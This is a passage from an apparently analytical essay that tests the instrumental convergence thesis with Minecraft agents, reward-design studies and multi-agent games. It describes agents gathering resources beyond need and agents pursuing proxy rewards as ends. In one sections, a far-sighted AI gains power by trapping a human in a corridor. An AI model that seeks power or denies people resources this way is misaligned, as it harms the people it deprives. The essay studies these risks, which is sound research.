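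They also gave an industry more credit if its customers were themselves important suppliers. The exponent fell to about 1.2, so suppliers ten times as important are only about 15 times rarer. This means that big suppliers tend to have other big suppliers as customers. Wood in Minecraft is a little like these suppliers, because it matters mostly for making the pickaxe that players need to get later materials.

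Research on general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and the electric motor, supports the same conclusion. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies*, describe them as technologies that many industries use, that keep improving, and that make further inventions worthwhile in the industries that adopt them. The last property strengthens a hub over time. When electric motors improve, factory owners have more reason to redesign their machines around electricity, and more machines then depend on it.

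These findings support the claim that the real economy has hubs, but they don't give a hub share comparable to the one for wood. The industry tables record what firms buy, and a firm may buy something it could easily replace. The tables also reflect Americans' goals, such as eating, driving and living in houses. An AI system with an unusual goal would weight the inputs differently, just as adding bookshelves and leather boots to the Minecraft list changed iron's share. The argument for energy is stronger than the argument for steel or advertising because it is based on physics and doesn't depend on what people like to buy.

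### Trade and substitutes

The count of 20 goals left out villagers, who provide the only real trade in an ordinary Minecraft world. They use emeralds as currency, and a player can avoid a lot of gathering by trading with them. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a cleric pays one emerald for 32 pieces of rotten flesh, which zombies drop, and a toolsmith sells a stone pickaxe for one emerald. After enough trades, the toolsmith may also offer an enchanted iron pickaxe for 8 to 22 emeralds. Other villagers sell bows, shears and compasses. A fisherman sells cod in a bucket, and the player can tip out the fish and keep the bucket.

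With these offers available, bows, buckets, iron pickaxes, shears and compasses no longer require wood. Neither do diamonds, since a player can mine them with the pickaxe from the toolsmith. In the strict count, the number of goals that need wood drops from 12 to six, the number that need stone drops from eight to two, and the number that need iron drops from six to none. Even the jukebox no longer requires iron, since it needed iron only for the pickaxe that mines its diamond.

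Hardly any sensible agent would take this route, because buying an iron pickaxe takes at least 256 pieces of rotten flesh, which are far more trouble to collect than the few materials needed to make one. In Arbital's example, paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco would get you there, but it isn't a good plan if someone else sells the ticket for $400. Convergence is a claim about the best plan for each goal, so an alternative matters only if it is good enough to compete with that plan. By that test, wood remains a hub for someone standing in a forest next to a village.

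Real economies have far more competing alternatives. A builder can use steel, concrete or timber, and a power company can burn gas or install solar panels, depending on the price. These alternatives make agents less likely to converge on any particular material, but do much less to stop them from converging on broader categories, because a company that switches from gas to solar still wants electricity. Wood in Minecraft is already a small category of this kind. Yi and colleagues' scoring rules accept 20 kinds of logs and stems for the first milestone, and an agent can use whichever tree is nearest.

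The bigger difference is what money can buy. Minecraft's villagers buy iron ingots (four for an emerald), coal and diamonds, but they don't sell any of the three. A player with a chest full of emeralds therefore can't buy the iron for a railway, whereas someone with a lot of real money usually can. Each villager's offer also closes after a fixed number of trades, often 12 or 16, until the villager restocks, and high demand raises the price.

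If Minecraft had a market that sold every item at a reasonable price, an agent could buy the door or the boat, so wood would no longer be necessary for any of the 20 goals. Emeralds wouldn't be necessary either, because the agent could still make everything itself. Wood and emeralds would both have a hub share of zero under the strict count, even though emeralds would now help with all 12 goals that used to require wood. Similarly, money can be useful for nearly every goal without being strictly necessary for any of them.

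A game without a market leaves out earning money, one of the most plausible examples of convergent resource acquisition. An agent that wants a compass and one that wants a boat both need wood, but their tasks diverge once they have it. In a market economy, both could do the same paid work for much longer and spend their earnings differently at the end. An observer who tracked only the materials they gathered might miss this overlap, because neither would gather any.

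### Known recipes and new ones

Minecraft agents can discover recipes they didn't know, but only the developers can add new ones, which can change what counts as a hub. Yi and colleagues use a version of the game in which bamboo planks count as planks, so an agent that starts near bamboo can make a crafting table without wood from a tree. Lee and colleagues' main experiments use an older version without bamboo planks, so agents there lack this substitute for the game's most important hub.

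People add to the real recipe graph all the time, and sometimes replace its hubs. According to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Most of the rest came from older sources such as steam and water. About two decades later, electric motors provided roughly half, so a factory owner who had stockpiled steam engines in 1899 would have converged on the wrong resource.

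A capable AI system might invent a way to reach its goal without the material everybody else is using, which Minecraft's fixed recipes don't allow. The possibility of invention therefore makes convergence on any specific input less likely. But research takes time, money, equipment and often a lot of computing power, whatever its aim. An agent that expects to invent something also has a reason to hold resources it can redirect later, since it doesn't yet know what the invention will require.

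Something similar happens in Minecraft when an agent doesn't know the recipes. Lee and colleagues' agent, XENON, starts with a language model's guesses about what each item requires, many of which are wrong. When it can't make an item, it first tries ingredients that worked for items with similar names. If it still can't make the item after more than three revisions, it plans to collect eight units of every material it has previously used in crafting, then tries again. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of another agent, ADAM, that assumes from the start that every item requires eight of everything.

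This is surplus gathering, measured against the true recipes, and it would look much the same whether the agent was trying to make a piston or a compass. It can also backfire. In one version of the game, the program that carried out the agents' plans never collected more than seven pieces of gold in an episode. ADAM's rule required eight before it tried anything new, so it never reached that step. When a more capable program did the digging, ADAM learned the requirements for about 60 percent of the 67 goals.

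The programmers wrote the rule of eight, so XENON and ADAM aren't evidence that agents hoard on their own. They do show why uncertainty about recipes can make a large, general stockpile sensible. Even a person with full knowledge may plan to gather more than is needed. For example, a human-written plan that Lee and colleagues gave their agent calls for seven logs to mine a diamond, although four are enough. Real agents face far more uncertainty than Minecraft players about what their projects will require, so the game probably understates convergence in this respect, at least among agents that have already learned the recipes.

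### How many goals, and how much

A hub share measures how many goals require a resource, but not how much of it they require. Wood's share is 100 percent on the benchmark of 67 goals, but most of that reflects a small amount of wood that an agent needs to gather only once. An agent that has used four logs to make an iron pickaxe has enough sticks and planks left over for the handle and fuel of a second. It also already has the crafting table, the furnace and the stone pickaxe, so the second iron pickaxe takes three more ore but no more logs or cobblestone.

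A real economy uses its hub resource, energy, continuously. The millionth paperclip takes energy just as the first did, and a server uses electricity for as long as it runs. Machines also wear out and need replacing. An AI system with an open-ended goal would therefore keep needing energy, while a Minecraft agent often needs no more wood after the first few minutes. Omohundro's claim that almost any goal benefits from having more resources fits energy and money much better than it fits wood in Minecraft.

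Minecraft exaggerates how widely agents will converge on any one material. Wood has few good substitutes in the game, agents can't invent new recipes that avoid it, and researchers tend to choose goals that depend on it. Real agents with different goals would seek a wider range of materials, so a forecast that they would all compete for steel or timber shouldn't rely on the game.

Minecraft has the opposite bias for general resources. A solo agent has almost no use for money, uses hardly any energy in crafting, and has little reason to prepare for unforeseen needs once it knows the recipes. In the real world, the usefulness of money, the need for energy, and uncertainty about future needs are among the main reasons to expect agents to keep acquiring resources. An agent that stops at four logs in Minecraft could still keep accumulating money or computing power elsewhere, and its behavior in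 the game wouldn't show whether it would.

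## Why Minecraft agents gather: rewards, human video and instructions

The recipes determine which materials a goal requires, but they don't explain why a particular agent collects them. One agent might work out that a pickaxe takes wood. Others might chop trees because their developers rewarded them for logs, because they learned from videos of people chopping trees, or because their instructions mention wood. Their behavior would look the same, but only the agent that worked out that it needed wood fits Bostrom's argument.

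One way to tell whether an agent found gathering as a means to its final goal is to ask whether it would still learn to chop trees if it had only that goal and nothing else pointing it toward wood. Researchers rarely run this experiment, but the training method often makes the likely answer fairly clear.

### Dreamer's twelve rewards

Dreamer found diamonds without watching anyone play, so it looks like the best case for gathering as a discovery, but its developers also rewarded it for items it obtained along the way. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists 12 items that each earned Dreamer one point the first time it obtained them in an episode: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The points for the first 11 are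 milestone rewards, meaning training rewards for intermediate items before the final goal.

Dreamer therefore earned as many points for a log as for a diamond. After 100 million steps of play, it scored an average of 9.1 points per episode and obtained a diamond in 0.4 percent of episodes, although it found at least one diamond in each of its ten training runs. Nearly all of its points came from the intermediate items. Its reward does not mark the diamond as the goal and the log as a means, even though people call Dreamer a diamond-finding agent.

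Some of Dreamer's gathering did go unrewarded. An iron pickaxe takes 18 pieces of raw material. Dreamer earned a point each for its first log, first cobblestone and first iron ore, but nothing for the other 15. It had to learn by trial and error to keep collecting, because it couldn't reach the next milestone without them. Collecting these 15 pieces is the best evidence of instrumental gathering in Dreamer, though all of them were required and a reward always followed soon after.

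Dreamer could hardly have learned this from a diamond reward alone. Its discount factor was 0.997 per step, at 20 steps per second, so a reward one minute away counted for less than 3 percent of an immediate one. A diamond 20 minutes away would have counted for almost nothing when the agent was about to cut its first tree.

The developers also rewarded survival a little. Dreamer lost a hundredth of a point for each heart of health it lost and regained that hundredth when the heart returned. Hafner and colleagues didn't investigate whether this helped. Death also ended the episode, so Dreamer missed any milestones it had yet to reach.

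### VPT and the videos it copied

An earlier agent from OpenAI learned from people first and from rewards later. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues paid contractors to record about 2,000 hours of play, including every keypress and mouse movement. They used the recordings to train a network to infer from video which keys the player pressed. This network then labeled about 70,000 hours of internet video, found with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners". Finally, they trained another network, the foundation model, to predict a player's next action from what had happened so far, so it plays by doing what a person would probably do next.

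The foundation model chopped trees, made planks, killed zombies, hunted animals, ate berries and took items from village chests, although nobody had rewarded it for anything in the game. It was much less productive than people, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour compared with the contractors' 5.44. Because the model learned by copying people, its tree chopping is evidence that people chop trees. If beginners follow Minecraft's official advice and collect 20 blocks of wood before crafting, the model may do the same even if it has no use for the wood.

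The videos used for training changed how much the model gathered and crafted, even though the recipes stayed the same. After Baker and colleagues trained it further on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house, it collected seven times as many logs as before, and made 59 times as many planks and 213 times as many crafting tables. When they instead used videos of people starting new worlds, it collected 4.3 times as many logs, and made 6.1 times as many planks and 2.5 times as many crafting tables.

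In another experiment, a version of the model received short captions. With "I'm going to chop wood", it collected more oak logs than with other captions. But captions naming an item to craft had no significant effect, even when the model already had the materials. The model seemed to make whatever human players usually make next, which looks more like habit than planning toward a goal.

Baker and colleagues then used rewards to train the model to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They worked backward through the recipes and rewarded each item along the way, up to a limit based on how many a human player might gather. All the rewards before the first diamond added up to 24 points. The first three diamonds and the first diamond pickaxe added 16 more. Diamonds and diamond pickaxes were the only items with no limit.

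A network trained from scratch on rewards, without the videos, earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Breaking one log takes about 60 consecutive steps of attacking the same block. An agent with a 50 percent chance of attacking at each step has about a one in a billion billion chance of attacking 60 times in a row. Dreamer used an easier setting for breaking blocks. With both videos and rewards, the best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of episodes, found a diamond in almost 20 percent, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent.

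The reward list also includes a small, accidental test of surplus gathering. Five logs are enough to craft everything on the list, but the researchers rewarded up to eight because spare wood can serve as fuel or replace a crafting table. The agent rarely collected the extra logs. The three extra logs together were worth only 3/8 of a point, while a single iron ore was worth 4/3, so it made sense to pursue other items in a ten-minute episode. The agent did learn to burn old wooden pickaxes as fuel once it was ready for iron tools. The list gave no points for saving wood this way, though the agent may have learned it from the videos.

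### Voyager and the prompt

Voyager, from 2023, gets its tasks and plans from a language model. Hafner and colleagues note that Voyager gets about as far through the crafting sequence as Dreamer, but with a scripting layer that provides ready-made, high-level actions.

The agent is prompted to make new discoveries, so its first log, first cobblestone and first iron ingot each count as a success, but a tenth log does not. It should therefore collect a wide variety of things, and it has no direct reason to stockpile any of them. If it does collect ten logs, its next task probably requires them. The language model was also presumably trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, so the agent doesn't need to discover that tools begin with wood.

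### Agents of 2025 and 2026

Newer agents are far more capable, but most still learn to gather from people. *GROW* (2026), which introduces a reinforcement learning method for agents that process images and text, says most existing approaches still depend heavily on imitation. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) presents an agent that learns first by imitation, then uses rewards to get better at recovering when it strays from the demonstrations. Among long tasks, it improved most on those that involve producing resources in several stages or reusing information from exploring. The agent got better at carrying out a chain of gathering, but it had demonstrations to learn from.

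Mirror, an agent from October 2026, comes closer to learning on its own. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is the first agent to make an iron pickaxe through practice alone, without rewards or recordings of players' keypresses. The paper contrasts it with Dreamer 4, which uses rewards and recorded actions, and with Pan-4B, which learned from 500,000 hours of internet video and then 2,000 hours of labeled play.

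Mirror has two parts. The first is a video model trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft footage from the VPT dataset. Given the agent's gameplay so far, it generates a short video of what a skilled player would see next. The second part, which starts with no training on the controls, predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that video, tries them, and learns from what happens on screen. If the agent hasn't yet learned to break a block, the video model keeps generating the same next step until a random variation in the agent's actions works.

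Mirror has no reward for wood, but it follows a planner trained on thousands of hours of people collecting it. The planner supplies a goal, which the other network turns into keypresses. When Ryu and colleagues gave the planner demonstrations of people making waterfalls, the same method produced an agent that could make them after five hours of play. Mirror shows that an agent can learn to gather without rewards, but it doesn't show that an agent would gather without people to copy.

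General-purpose language models provide a better test, because researchers can give them a distant goal and let them work out the steps. In *LiveCraft*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026) started four models with nothing and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, within ten hours. A separate program tracked 76 checkpoints by reading the game's internal state, which the models couldn't see. Each model made one attempt in each version of the test.

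Claude Opus 5.5 passed 25 checkpoints and GPT-6 Astra passed one when they had only screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse, and the game kept running between actions. Opus 5.5 passed 45 when it had ready-made actions and the game paused between them. Nobody had trained the models on this task with milestone rewards, and their goal was to kill a dragon, with no mention of wood, so any logs they collected were a means to something else.

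The models were almost certainly trained on guides to Minecraft, so they may have recalled the route instead of working it out. The gathering is still instrumental, just as someone following a cake recipe buys eggs for the sake of the cake. But the result depends on knowledge that people wrote down, so four such models don't count as four independent discoveries that wood is useful. The scores also measure progress, so they don't show whether the models collected more than they needed.

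### An agent that gathered and starved

Rewarding an agent for items and watching what else it learns should be a more direct test of instrumental convergence. Researchers in the Algoverse AI research program tried this in 2025. They started with the VPT model that OpenAI had trained to make diamond pickaxes. They gave it one point for each common item, such as dirt or cobblestone, five for mid-tier materials, such as coal, and 25 for rarer ones. They gave no reward for eating, building shelter or avoiding damage. They hypothesized that the agent would learn to survive anyway, because a dead agent can't collect anything.

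The agent gathered common and rare materials effectively, but it kept dying of hunger or in attacks at night, and it never learned to eat or build a shelter.

This appears to be evidence against convergence on survival. Staying alive is supposed to be the clearest case of a useful intermediate goal, yet this agent, which had an open-ended reward for collecting things, failed to pursue it. The agent did succeed at gathering, but that doesn't support the thesis, because the rewards and the starting model both favored gathering. Survival was the one behavior the agent would have had to find for itself.

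The other possible explanation is that the agent couldn't learn these skills under the experiment's conditions. The Algoverse team favored this explanation, arguing that the starting model had no useful representation of food or shelter. The model's training history makes that plausible. Baker and colleagues' original foundation model did hunt animals and eat berries, but they then trained a smaller version on about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes. A ten-minute episode in a new world ends around the first sunset, before the agent has to survive a night and usually before it would starve, so there would have been little to sustain any habit of eating. Baker and colleagues also found that reward training can erase skills before they become useful, and they added a penalty for departing from the original model to prevent this.

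Two other Algoverse experiments help to separate the readings. In one, the team rewarded the same starting model for exploring and staying alive, deducted 300 points for dying and further points for taking damage, and started 70 percent of episodes at night. The agent learned to avoid hostile creatures, drowning and falls, and to behave differently after dark. The starting model could therefore learn at least some survival skills when rewarded for them directly, so its failure in the item experiment wasn't simply a lack of ability. But the team didn't report that it learned to eat or build.

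In the other experiment, the team tried to teach the model to make an iron sword in five phases, with rewards for the materials needed in each. An iron sword takes almost the same materials as the iron pickaxe the model could already make, but the model either stuck to its old behavior or wandered at random. The team trained it for only 10,000 game ticks per phase, a little over eight minutes of play, on ten copies of the game at once. Since direct rewards had no effect on a nearly familiar task, it isn't surprising that the indirect benefit of eating had no effect either.

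The team suggested that the model had an internal goal left over from its earlier training, which overrode the new rewards. Habit would explain the same behavior with fewer assumptions. A network that copies human play and then practices one route a million times may keep following that route without having a goal for doing so.

The item-collecting agent may also have lost very little by dying. If the game restarted after each death, as the team says it does in standard training, the agent kept the reward for everything it had collected and started again in a new world in daylight, surrounded by dirt and trees. A player in that position has much less reason to build a shelter than one who would lose the rest of the game by dying.

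Evidence from stronger agents also favors the explanation based on ability. In Xie and colleagues' survival tasks, dying doesn't reduce the score, but it loses the agent time, and the run ends after 50 deaths, so staying alive is useful only as a means to a higher score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash died an average of 27 times per task when the game ran in real time, but only 0.9 times when the game paused while the model was thinking. For Opus 5.5, the average fell from 8.6 to 1.1. This is partly because less game time passes with pausing, but deaths per hour of game time also tended to fall. The goals were the same in both versions, so the extra deaths in real time seem to come from slow reactions rather than indifference to dying.

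The Algoverse result is good evidence that rewarding an agent for gathering doesn't automatically teach it to survive. It is only weak evidence against Bostrom's thesis, which concerns agents intelligent enough to see what helps them. A better test would take an agent that can already eat and build a shelter when told to, give it a single life, and reward it only for items. If that agent let itself starve, that would be stronger evidence against the thesis.

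### Rewarding an agent for having options

In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), Ji, Lin and colleagues gave agents no task and trained them to reach situations from which they could do many different things. They used a fast version of Crafter, Hafner's 2D imitation of Minecraft, with no reward for any of its 22 achievements.

They measured an agent's options by its empowerment, which they define as:

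empowerment(s) = the largest possible value of I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s)

Here, s is the agent's current state, Z is a randomly chosen label that determines which skill the agent uses, and S₊ is a state it reaches later. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the later state reveals about the label. Suppose an agent has eight equally likely skills, each leading to a recognizably different result. The result then identifies the skill, so the empowerment is 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. If the agent is trapped and all eight skills lead to the same result, the empowerment is zero.

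Empowerment measures only how many distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. Unlike Turner's POWER, it doesn't involve goals. Ji and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to predict which skill the agent used. One policy spends the first 100 steps of an episode seeking a state with high estimated empowerment. Another policy then carries out a randomly chosen skill for up to 900 steps.

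The agents collected wood and saplings, built crafting tables, and made tools. They unlocked seven to eight achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without task rewards. They also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Early in training, they sometimes surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables, which the researchers describe as building a house.

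The agents gathered resources without a particular goal, but the researchers measured options only over the agent's inventory, which favored gathering and crafting from the start. The classifier's input was 12 numbers describing what the agent was carrying, with nothing about its location, health or surroundings. An agent could therefore raise its score only by becoming able to produce different inventories. The two-phase design does resemble the situation of an agent that has to prepare before learning its task, but the choice of measure makes the result weaker support for convergent resource acquisition than it appears.

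Ji and colleagues left health, hunger and thirst out of the measure because an agent could otherwise have gained options by learning to control those numbers precisely, including by hurting itself. Their other experiments show how much the choice of variables matters. In one, a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. The robot moved to the middle of the arena, away from the walls, when the measure covered all 42 numbers describing the scene, but it went to the ball when the measure covered only the ball's position. In Crafter, an agent whose measure was based on its position might similarly have sought open ground instead of filling its inventory.

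The survival behavior is more persuasive because health was not part of the measure. Avoiding zombies was useful because an agent that dies can no longer change its inventory. However, the evidence for this behavior is mainly examples, and the houses may have another explanation, since placing a plant or a crafting table uses up materials and so also changes the inventory.

The achievement count is also an imperfect sign of option-seeking. Ji and colleagues' method first rewards exploration, then gradually corrects the reward so that it estimates empowerment. Without this correction, agents still unlocked more than nine achievements. Some of the gathering may therefore come from exploring with varied skills rather than from a preference for states with many options.

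Having options was also these agents' final goal. The experiment shows that in Crafter, tools and materials let an agent reach a wider range of inventories. It leaves open whether an agent whose only goal is a diamond would collect materials it doesn't expect to need.

### How a means becomes an end

Milestone rewards can cause a similar change by accident. A designer who wants an agent to find diamonds might also reward it for collecting logs, to speed up learning, and the agent may end up pursuing logs for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how badly this can turn out.

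The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. From there, it can try to move to an intermediate state, where it loses one point per step. There it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state. Suppose the goal gives 20 points and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in 100. An agent that always tries to move on takes about 102 steps per round and gains 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

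Now suppose the designer tries to help by adding one point for the intermediate state instead of subtracting one. Under the new reward, an agent that keeps moving on earns about 0.21 points per step, but one that stays in the intermediate state earns one point per step. The best policy is now to stay there forever. Under the original reward, that policy loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

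According to Marklund and colleagues, this mistake is especially harmful when an environment has two features. The real goal gives a high reward but the agent can rarely reach it, and a useful intermediate state has little value in itself but is easy to return to. Minecraft has both, since diamonds are rare and trees are common. If a designer gave one point per log and 100 per diamond, an agent that chopped a log every five seconds would earn 240 points in 20 minutes. A skilled player might find one diamond in that time, which would earn 100 points.

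Dreamer couldn't have this problem because its developers rewarded each item only once per episode. VPT's limits served the same purpose, but Baker and colleagues still had to work around smaller versions of the problem. A reward for 20 planks could distract the agent from making a crafting table, so they divided each item's reward by the number they expected the agent to need. The fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but this leaves behind the crafting table that the agent needs for a stone pickaxe. The Algoverse team made collecting things the agent's goal by rewarding each item separately, so 25 blocks of dirt earned as much as one rare material.

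This can happen even when designers don't deliberately reward the means. Many AI systems learn their reward from people's choices between examples of behavior, and people often prefer an example because of what they expect it to lead to. Marklund and colleagues show that a standard learning method can wrongly count this expectation as part of the reward. They describe an agent that learned Montezuma's Revenge from such a reward and stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely, because the learned reward rewarded it for being there, a step toward getting the key.

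Turner's caution about rewards applies here too, since rewarding an agent for logs might produce only a habit of chopping and not a desire for logs. But if it does produce something like a desire for wood itself, the agent has no reason to stop at four logs, whereas an agent that wants wood for a pickaxe loses interest once it has enough.

This is a different route to convergent resource acquisition from the one Bostrom described. If developers of many different AI systems all rewarded revenue or computing power as signs of progress, their systems could come to seek the same resources without reasoning that those resources would help. The risk may be greater outside Minecraft. Researchers can cap the reward at eight logs because they know the recipe takes five, but nobody has an exact list of what a business or a research project will need.

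### Where each agent's gathering came from

The table gives the main source of each agent's gathering and compares the amount with what its goal required.

| Agent | Source of its gathering | Required or surplus |
|---|---|---|
| VPT foundation model (2022) | Human video | No set goal to compare with |
| VPT with rewards (2022) | Human video, then rewards for listed items up to a limit | Mostly required; it rarely collected the extra logs, despite a reward |
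| Dreamer (2023) | Rewards for the first of each of 12 items; it learned to collect the rest as means | Required |
| Voyager (2023) | A prompt that asks for new discoveries | Required for its tasks; new items also count as successes |
| Algoverse item collector (2025) | Human video and earlier rewards, then a reward for every item | Neither, because the items were the goal |
| Mirror (2026) | A planner that learned from human video | Required for the pickaxe; any surplus is unknown |
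| Language models in Xie and colleagues' dragon task (2026) | A distant goal, plus what they already knew about the game | Required for the goal; any surplus is unknown |
| Ji and colleagues' Crafter agents (2026) | A reward for having many possible inventories | Surplus, because they gathered before they had a task |

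## Abundant resources and the absence of rivals

An agent alone in a new Minecraft world has far more wood, stone and iron around it than it could use, and no one else is there, so its gathering deprives nobody, whatever the motive. The worry about advanced AI is that its gathering would leave people with less. A solo game can't show whether an agent would let that happen, however long the agent keeps gathering.

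### How much one player has

The border of the world lies 29,999,984 blocks from the center, according to Minecraft Wiki's *World boundary*. A block is a meter wide, so the map is a square about 60,000 kilometers wide, with an area of 3.6 billion square kilometers, about seven times the surface of the Earth. Walking from the center to the border would take around 80 days without a break. *Governing online goods* (Frey, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), a study of the rules that online communities write, calls land like this "functionally unconstrained."

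Iron is rarer than wood but still plentiful. The game builds terrain in chunks, which are columns 16 blocks long and 16 wide, and Minecraft Maps' *Best Y Level for Iron in Minecraft* lists 110 veins of iron per chunk in the current release. Most of these never appear, because 90 of them fall at heights between 80 and 320, which is mostly open air outside the mountains, but about 20 are lower down. Even if each chunk held only three blocks of ore, the whole map would have enough for 14 trillion iron pickaxes.

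Many materials also come back. Leaves from a felled tree drop saplings, which grow into new trees, and new animals and monsters keep appearing. Even iron is renewable, because the iron golems that guard villages drop it when they die, and players build farms that produce and kill the golems automatically. In Minecraft Feedback's *Stop Iron Golem Farm*, a player complains that these farms yield more than 50 times as much iron as mining, so that "the need to conserve important resources goes away."

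Shortages do happen locally. As Sportskeeda points out in a guide to farms for new players, the nearest trees get farther away as the player cuts them down. But the player then only has to walk farther or wait for saplings to grow. According to Ronlab Wiki's *Renewable resource*, running out completely is unlikely in a normal world but can be a bigger problem on some other maps, such as skyblock, where the player starts on a tiny floating island, and combat maps, where getting more may mean conquering land.

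With so much wood nearby, a lone agent has little reason to keep spare logs in a chest.

### What a rival adds

Suppose two players share an island with plenty of stone and iron but only six logs, and each wants an iron pickaxe. The usual method takes four logs. If one player takes four first, the other has two left and can't make a pickaxe alone. In a forest, both players would have enough wood regardless of who arrived first.

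The first player doesn't need the last two logs for crafting, but taking them now keeps the other player from getting a pickaxe and mining the same diamonds. This matters only if the other player's success would leave the first player worse off. If both players just want to own a pickaxe and not mine with it, neither gains anything by denying the other wood.

An early lead can also grow. Suppose every felled tree gives two saplings, the island has room for 24 trees, and one player starts planting one growth cycle before the other. When the first player has two trees, the second has one. Both numbers double each cycle until the island is full, with 16 trees for the first player and eight for the second. A head start of one cycle has given the first player two-thirds of the land. On an ordinary map, the second player would stay one cycle behind.

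Rivals also make guarding worthwhile. If a chest holds ten minutes' work and a rival would empty it half the time, the expected loss is five minutes. A wall that takes one minute to build and keeps the rival out therefore saves four minutes on average, but a player with no rivals would waste the minute and the stone.

But rivalry can also reduce gathering. A full chest attracts thieves, and a player who expects to lose half of any reserve has less reason to build one. Trade can reduce gathering too, because if one player farms while the other mines, they need fewer tools between them. Sharing helps even more on the island, because the wood and tools left over from one iron pickaxe are enough to make a second without more logs. Two players who cooperate therefore need four logs in total, instead of the eight they would need if they worked separately by the usual method. Tarsney argues with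 his pizza example that one agent's power needn't limit another's if their wishes are compatible.

So theory alone doesn't settle whether agents that share a limited supply will gather more or less than a lone agent. Experiments with other games give some idea of what the answer depends on.

### Fighting over apples

The classic experiment, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), used much simpler learning agents than today's. It put two agents in a game called Gathering, where each earned one point for every apple it picked. Apples grew back after a fixed delay. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earned no points, so an agent's only reason to do it was to have the apples to itself.

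The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit kept the rival away, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were plentiful and removal was brief, they learned to be much less aggressive.

Suppose, for example, that a patch produces one apple every five steps and two agents share it equally, so each gets 0.1 apples per step. An agent that removes its rival for 25 steps gains an extra 2.5 apples, and if aiming takes five steps, it forgoes 0.5 apples to do so. If apples instead grow back faster than both agents together can pick them, removing the rival gains the agent nothing, and it still loses the apples it could have picked while aiming.

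Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more readily, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. But when apples were very abundant, even these agents didn't learn to attack. Wood is similarly abundant in a solo Minecraft world with its endless forest, so an agent's peaceful behavior there is no evidence that it would stay peaceful on the island with six logs.

Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with larger neural networks attacked more, and they attributed this to attacking being a harder skill than gathering apples. An agent can pick apples without paying attention to its rival, but it has to track the rival to hit it. In their second game, in which two wolves hunt the same prey, cooperation was the harder skill, and larger networks made agents more cooperative. Whether more capable agents fight more therefore depends partly on whether fighting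 or cooperating takes more skill.

Gathering is a rare case in which agents rewarded only for collecting things acted against each other. It has an important gap as evidence for instrumental convergence, though, because both agents had the same goal of collecting apples, which gave them a direct reason to compete. The thesis is about agents with different goals that compete for the same means.

Researchers still use Gathering. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the programs that control the agents, and the paper notes that attacks in Gathering waste time and lower the total harvest. The paper also uses Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough and an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam. An agent in Cleanup benefits from having rivals, because if it drove them all away, it would have to do all the cleaning itself.

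### Rivals with unrelated goals

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied the missing case, in which the two agents' goals are unrelated. *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022) extends Turner's POWER to two agents in a maze with 31 open squares. One agent represents a human and learns first. The other represents a powerful AI and learns the best response to the policy the human has settled on. Harris and Suo drew the two agents' rewards independently, so neither had a built-in reason to help or harm the other.

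They then calculated each agent's POWER for every arrangement of the two agents in the maze. A correlation of 1 between the two agents' POWER would mean that the same arrangements were good for both. A negative correlation would mean that arrangements good for one tend to be bad for the other.

| Correlation between the agents' POWER | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
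| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the goals are unrelated. When agents can block each other, two short-sighted agents both lose options by standing next to each other, so they share an interest in keeping apart, and the conflict between them shrinks a little. With a far-sighted AI, blocking increases the conflict, because the AI has the most POWER when it can trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo found that this advantage appeared quite suddenly as they raised the discount factor above about 0.9.

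The corridor illustrates the value of denial well, because the AI gains from controlling who can leave, not from the corridor itself.

The negative correlations between agents that can pass through each other are less convincing. In this model, each agent's reward depends on where both of them are standing, so every step the AI takes changes what the human can earn. Most goals in Minecraft don't depend on other players' positions in this way. A player looking for diamonds doesn't care where another player is standing, as long as there are diamonds left. The maze also contains nothing to collect, so the model is about position and movement. Extending it to stockpiles of wood or money requires a further argument.

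### Competition with Minecraft's own recipes

*PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets two teams of two agents against each other in two-minute Minecraft matches. In the simpler game, Mushroom War, each team has its own mushroom patch and scores a point for every mushroom it harvests there. Slime in the area stops the mushrooms from growing back, so the team has to keep clearing it. A team can sabotage its opponents by breaking their mushrooms or placing slime in their area.

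The researchers wrote four scripted teams for this game: one that breaks mushrooms, one that places slime, one that does both and one that does neither. The team that did neither scored the most points, and the team that only placed slime won almost as often. Breaking mushrooms lowered the opponents' scores, but it left the team less time to harvest, and the opponents could pick up some of what fell.

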